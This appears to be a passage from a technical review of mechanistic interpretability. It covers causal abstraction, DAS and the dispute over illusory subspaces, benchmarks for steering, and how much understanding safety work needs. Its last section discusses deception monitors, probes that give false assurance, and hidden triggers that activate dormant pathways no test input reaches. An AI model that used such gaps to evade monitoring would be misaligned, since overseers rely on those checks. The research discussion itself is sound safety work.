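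### Geiger's reply

Geiger had given Sutter and colleagues feedback on their paper, and replied to it within weeks. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem and connect it to an old philosophical argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical object implements almost any computation.

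In reply, they distinguish between a network implementing an algorithm and the algorithm explaining the network. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps and are willing to let that class be very wide. A researcher could in principle use even a contrived map to control the network through the algorithm's variables, and on their view of causation that is enough for a minimal notion of implementation.

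Geiger and colleagues illustrate the drawback of a wide definition with a small circuit for the equality task. The circuit compares the first pair, as the natural algorithm does, but computes the final answer directly from all four objects and has no component for the second comparison. A suitable map can still recover the second comparison from the first and the final answer, so under a wide definition the circuit implements the natural algorithm. But to force the first comparison to come out as "different", a researcher has to rewrite the rule that computes the final answer, because setting a value is no longer enough. Many people would deny that this circuit really uses the algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation.

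They want explanations to generalise, because researchers see only a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to know what the network will do on new inputs or after more training. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing the results of the two comparisons, the same method should work with arrows. A map should likewise carry over if it follows how the network works, but not if it was built to fit particular examples. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as a price given in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

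The reply partly meets the objection by giving researchers a reason to reject the maps for the random Pythia models, and the failure on new names suggests that the test works in practice. Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation should play a crucial role. But Geiger and colleagues give no rule for choosing the maps beforehand, and they expect the right restrictions to differ between types of system and between tasks. Researchers can therefore find out that a map was bad, but they still have no canonical mediators to start from. When they claim that a network implements an algorithm, they also have to state which class of maps they used, because a high IIA means little otherwise.

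They also understate how easily the problem arises. They say that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps strikingly hard to learn, even with reversible neural networks. That fits the algorithm that stayed near 50% and the failure on new names, but in the main Pythia experiment, reversible networks learned perfect maps for untrained models.

### Curved representations

By 2026 Geiger was arguing that researchers should study a different kind of part. In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues at Goodfire describe many cases in which activations for related concepts form a curve or a surface. For example, language models arrange the months of the year in a loop.

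Their demonstration uses mountain car, a standard simulation of a car in a valley. They trained a model to predict the next image from the car's position, its momentum and a random push left or right. When they plotted the model's activations for images of the car in different places, the points formed a curve, with nearby positions of the car at nearby points. They fitted a smooth curve to these points. When they moved the activations along it, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled. Some straight lines crossed another part of the curve, and the car jumped to the corresponding place.

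This still tests hypotheses by intervention, but the unit is now a curve. The article also repeats the review's criticism that SAEs ignore geometry. Goodfire's researchers found a curve in a language model that arranges words by how closely they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". Reconstructing it took 23 SAE items. Their automatic labels described such things as words beginning with "Port" or "Hor", and none mentioned rhyme. The researchers found the curve without supervision, using a method they had not yet published. If that method works widely, curves would be a serious candidate for the units the review called for. The mountain-car model is weaker evidence on this point, because its makers already knew that position was the variable to look for.

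The results might seem to count against DAS, which looks for flat subspaces, but a curve can lie inside a flat subspace just as a circle lies on a sheet of paper. Suppose a model stores the months on a circle:

$$h = c + \cos(\theta)\,u + \sin(\theta)\,v$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions, $c$ is the circle's centre, and $\theta$ is 0° for January, 90° for April, 180° for July and 270° for October. Every month lies in the plane of $u$ and $v$. If DAS learns that plane, swapping April into January replaces the coordinates (1, 0) with (0, 1), and the activations become exactly those for April. This works even if nobody knows that the months form a circle.

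Swapping only one direction fails. If only the first coordinate is swapped, the result is (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any month. Steering can also fail. The step from January to April is (−1, 1). Adding it to July, at (−1, 0), should give October, three months later, at (0, −1), but it gives (−2, 1), which is far outside the circle.

The curves are therefore evidence against methods that treat a concept as a single direction, including ordinary steering vectors and the usual interpretation of SAE latents, but not against linear subspaces of two or more dimensions. Goodfire notes in its article that some definitions of "linear" allow curved geometry, but that it uses the narrow one. DAS would find the plane but would not show that the model uses only a circle within it.

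Linear maps fail on some representations. In 2024 Róbert Csordás, Geiger and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored a symbol's identity as a direction and its place in the sequence as a magnitude. When the same symbol occurred twice, both occurrences lay along one line, so no rotation could give each place its own subspace. Mueller and colleagues mention this kind of storage as a possible reason the carry was so hard to find. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but most of the studies they survey searched only with linear maps.

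## What counts as a validated explanation, and how much of one safety work needs

A researcher who finds the plane in which a model stores the months has only a hypothesis about how the model uses it. The review's complaint that the field takes hypotheses for conclusions has two causes behind it. Testing costs a lot of time and labour, and a faithful explanation is hard to tell from a merely plausible one. Sharkey and colleagues list several ways to test an explanation, ending with the most demanding:

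1. Predict something new, such as how strongly a part will respond to an unfamiliar input, or what will change downstream if someone disables it.
2. Explain the network's failures, or use the explanation to design an input that fools it.
3. Rebuild part of the network by hand, as Cammarata and colleagues did with curve detectors.
4. Recover a known answer, in a network whose algorithm the researchers already know.
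5. Use the explanation for a practical purpose, such as debugging a classifier.
6. Do so better than competing methods, on tasks that nobody picked to flatter the explanation.

They add that few researchers attempt the last test, and that interpretability tools have not proved consistently useful when they do.

Ordinary training doesn't supply a known answer, so researchers have to build one in. They can compile a simple program directly into a network's weights or use interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. This training works like DAS in reverse, fixing the place that should carry a variable and changing the network. To make ten chosen neurons hold the carry, a researcher has the network add 17 and 25 with those neurons' values taken from 30 + 47, which has no carry, and adjusts the weights until it answers 32 instead of 42. After many such swaps,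 the researcher knows where the carry is and can check whether another method finds it. But the training doesn't guarantee that the rest of the network is irrelevant, and a method that works on networks built this way may still fail on ordinary ones.

The list doesn't specify which test to use or when to choose it. With six kinds available, a researcher who chooses after seeing the results can often find one that the hypothesis passes. This is a good reason to fix criteria in advance and build shared benchmarks, as Geiger asked researchers to do in 2024. The review mentions, but does not settle, a dispute that depended partly on the choice of test.

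### Can DAS find a pathway the network does not use?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can change a network's answer exactly as predicted and still mislead researchers about how the network works. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number. It turns the input $x$ into three internal values, $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and computes the output as

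$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

Only $h_3$ carries the number to the output. Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ disconnected because its value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call $h_2$ dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher swaps in values from a run on 5. Swapping $h_3$ changes the output to 5, as it should. The researcher could instead swap along the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$ and by 0 in $h_2$, so the swap adds 2 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$. The values of $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ become 3, 2 and 1. The output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, but it now depends on $h_2$, which the network never uses.

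DAS searches for any direction that gives the right output, so it could find a mixture like this one. Makelov and colleagues looked for such a case in GPT-2 Small using unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives milk to someone. The right completion is "Mary". The variable was the order of the two names, and a successful swap should make the model answer "John".

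Earlier work had traced this information to certain attention heads. It had found almost no contribution from the layer-8 MLP, a block that processes each position in the text separately. This block computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions cannot affect the output. DAS found an effective direction there anyway. It also found one in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. The table gives the average share of the model's preference for the right name that each swap removed, and how often the model then gave the other name:

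| What the researchers swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, most of the effect vanished when the researchers removed a component that does nothing by itself. Every part of the residual stream is connected to something later, so there they instead removed the part that three heads known to matter for the task do not read, and most of the effect survived. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which is hard to explain if DAS was detecting something the MLP had learned. They recommend using DAS at bottlenecks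 such as the residual stream and checking its results by other means.

Work by Makelov and colleagues also weakens the review's test of practical usefulness. The ROME method rewrites a fact in a language model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, by editing the weights of one layer. Peter Hase and colleagues had found that such edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that in many layers a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction, so it too can work by opening a dormant pathway. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

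In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), which Geiger signed for the Pr(Ai)²R Group, Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that the swaps reveal real facts about how networks distribute information, and that a good explanation can fail the test for illusions. They apply the test to $h_3$ in the copying network. Without its disconnected part, the direction of $h_3$ shrinks to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this shorter direction raises the output only from 1 to 1.8.

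This figure depends on leaving the direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define swaps along directions of length one, and with that correction the output is 5. The output is also 5 for the misleading mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$, so both directions pass the test. With either calculation, the test cannot distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the toy example, because a change of coordinates lets the mixture take over the role of $h_3$. Their argument relies on real models, where such a change would have to mix separate components.

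Wu and colleagues judge the GPT-2 result by the last column of the table, and read the 4.2% there as a failure to find anything. They got about the same score when they repeated the experiment, compared with 70% in the residual stream. They object that the other measure can change even when the model's behaviour doesn't. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for it is halved but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended that measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to a signal, and that three as strong as this one would change the answer.

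The two groups also disagree about a factual recall experiment in which DAS directions did change many answers. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that this shows only that some direction can make the model return the other answer, and that DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples.

Both groups would discard the MLP direction and keep the one in the residual stream. They still disagree about whether an effect that appears only under intervention belongs in an explanation of what the network normally does. A high score on new examples is a sensible safeguard, but Wu and colleagues do not show that dormant pathways must score low, and they do not address the random-matrix result. The extra checks are therefore worth running even if one accepts Wu and colleagues' view of the word "illusion".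 Nanda and Geiger, who were on opposite sides, both co-wrote the review. Relations were friendly, and Makelov and colleagues thank Geiger for "thoughtful pushback" and for help in writing parts of their paper.

### Testing the measures themselves

Such disputes are hard to settle in language models because nobody knows the right explanation. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) instead used ten systems that people already understand, including a gas of simulated particles, a population of predators and prey, a 1970s microprocessor and a small transformer compiled from a known program. They made faulty versions of each system's accepted explanation and tested which of more than thirty measures could tell the accepted explanation from the faulty ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, a good measure had to give the right explanation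 an error of at most 0.10 and a faulty one an error of at least 0.15.

Causal measures did best overall. The researchers then built six small models with faults that are invisible in ordinary behaviour or appear only under particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) caught two. It checks only the final output, so it can miss a wrong intermediate step. A new measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, caught all six. It intervenes on several variables at once and puts random noise into the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. If the noise changes the result, the explanation has omitted something that matters. Without this noise test, the measure missed two faults, one of them a hidden common cause.

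This is good evidence that a high IIA is not enough, but weaker evidence that the new measure is enough. The same researchers designed both the measure and the faults. In the main benchmark, the noise test had something to act on in only two systems, a logic circuit and a gene network. The researchers also acknowledge that a contrived alignment map could still pass, which is the problem Sutter and colleagues raised.

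The noise test can also penalize a correct explanation for leaving out a dormant pathway, one that no input ever uses. In the copying network, the correct explanation includes only $h_3$, but noise in $h_2$ would change the output. Méloux and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in one of their six experiments, where noise pushed a system into states it would not normally reach and raised the error of the valid explanation.

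For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to expose a faulty explanation, but rarer errors take more. If an explanation is wrong on a fraction $p$ of inputs, finding the error takes on the order of $1/p$ random interventions, regardless of the network's size. Finding an error that occurs on one input in a million would therefore take millions of tests, and some of the failures that worry safety researchers may be at least that rare.

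### Steering and the competition from prompts

When the goal is to steer a model, SAEs have done poorly on the review's hardest test, which is to beat other methods. In the October 2024 talk, Geiger complained that researchers seldom compared steering with the obvious alternatives. For example, someone who wants an angry model can fine-tune it on angry text or just ask it to be angry. Geiger knew of no setting in which steering was clearly the better choice, and suggested looking for one among cases where the prompt is already full of instructions.

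*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu built with Geiger and others, made the comparison. In an example from Geiger's lecture slides, the model has to answer the question "Who are you?" while bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Other language models then score the answer from 0 to 2 on its coherence, on how well it follows the prompt and on how far it includes the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

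$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

The harmonic mean is low if any one score is low. Scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, so a method gets no credit for making the model write incoherently about a concept such as bridges. Prompting did best, and SAEs did worse than several simple baselines.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut this result. They brought SAEs close to the benchmark's fine-tuning reference by using supervision to choose and label the dictionary items, so the original test had understated what the dictionaries contain. Researchers usually label SAE items based on the texts that activate them, and those labels may not describe what the items do when amplified. However, the improvement came from supervision, which fits Geiger's view that a researcher who can already state a concept should use labelled data to find it.

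AxBench measures control, which is only loosely related to understanding. A prompt can make a model mention a bridge without showing how the model represents bridges, and a dictionary item that steers badly may still play a part in the model's ordinary computation. The benchmark is a strong reason not to choose SAEs for steering, but it doesn't show whether they help researchers discover what a model has learned.

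### What safety work requires

Some safety work needs only shallow explanations. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a deception monitor that cannot tell whether a model is deceiving someone or has only recognised deception in a text. It will raise false alarms, but it can still catch real deception. They thought evaluations of this kind were probably already feasible. Another kind of monitor would flag actions a model takes for abnormal internal reasons. It would not have to describe those reasons, but it would need a reliable way to divide the network into mechanisms.

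Claims that something is absent require much more. To rule out any mechanism that would make a network deliberately misbehave, researchers would have to find all the network's mechanisms and understand them well. A narrower claim, such as that the network contains nothing related to bioweapons, might need only basic descriptions, but they would have to cover every part of the network. Mathematical proof is further off. The review cites researchers who proved accuracy bounds for a one-layer transformer on an artificial task, but only with great difficulty.

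A dormant pathway is a distraction in an explanation of how GPT-2 chooses between Mary and John, but it may be the main concern in a claim that a model cannot misbehave. A hidden trigger could activate a mechanism that stayed inactive on every test input. Researchers would need to know whether any real input can activate the pathway, and activating it artificially with a swap does not show this.

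Sharkey and colleagues also warn that interpretability could give false assurance about safety. A monitor that raises no alarm may have learned the wrong signal, because activations have so many dimensions that a probe can easily fit a coincidental pattern. They recommend testing probes on data that differs from the training data in ways relevant to the task.

Geiger's division of aims into prediction, control and understanding helps sort these jobs. Monitoring is mostly prediction. In the talk, Geiger suggested training probes on what a model will do instead of on what its input contains, because this may be more relevant to safety. Geiger did not consider prediction or control the core of mechanistic interpretability. A researcher can therefore hold claims about mechanisms to the strict standard of intervention and still use a correlational monitor, as long as nobody presents the monitor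 as an account of the mechanism, which a claim of absence does need.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind said that they had turned away from ambitious reverse engineering. They now choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, measure progress on concrete proxy tasks, and try simple methods first. This approach needs less than full understanding, and it puts the review's tests of usefulness ahead of its tests of completeness.

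Jack Lindsey, who signed the review for Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production.

At least one leading company now uses interpretability tools such as these monitors on its deployed models, so the review's remark that the field had produced few tools for making leading systems safer in the real world is out of date. But Lindsey's team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so the review's warning about false assurance still applies. A fluent translation of a model's activations can be wrong, just as a plausible neuron label can, and it needs the same kinds of test.
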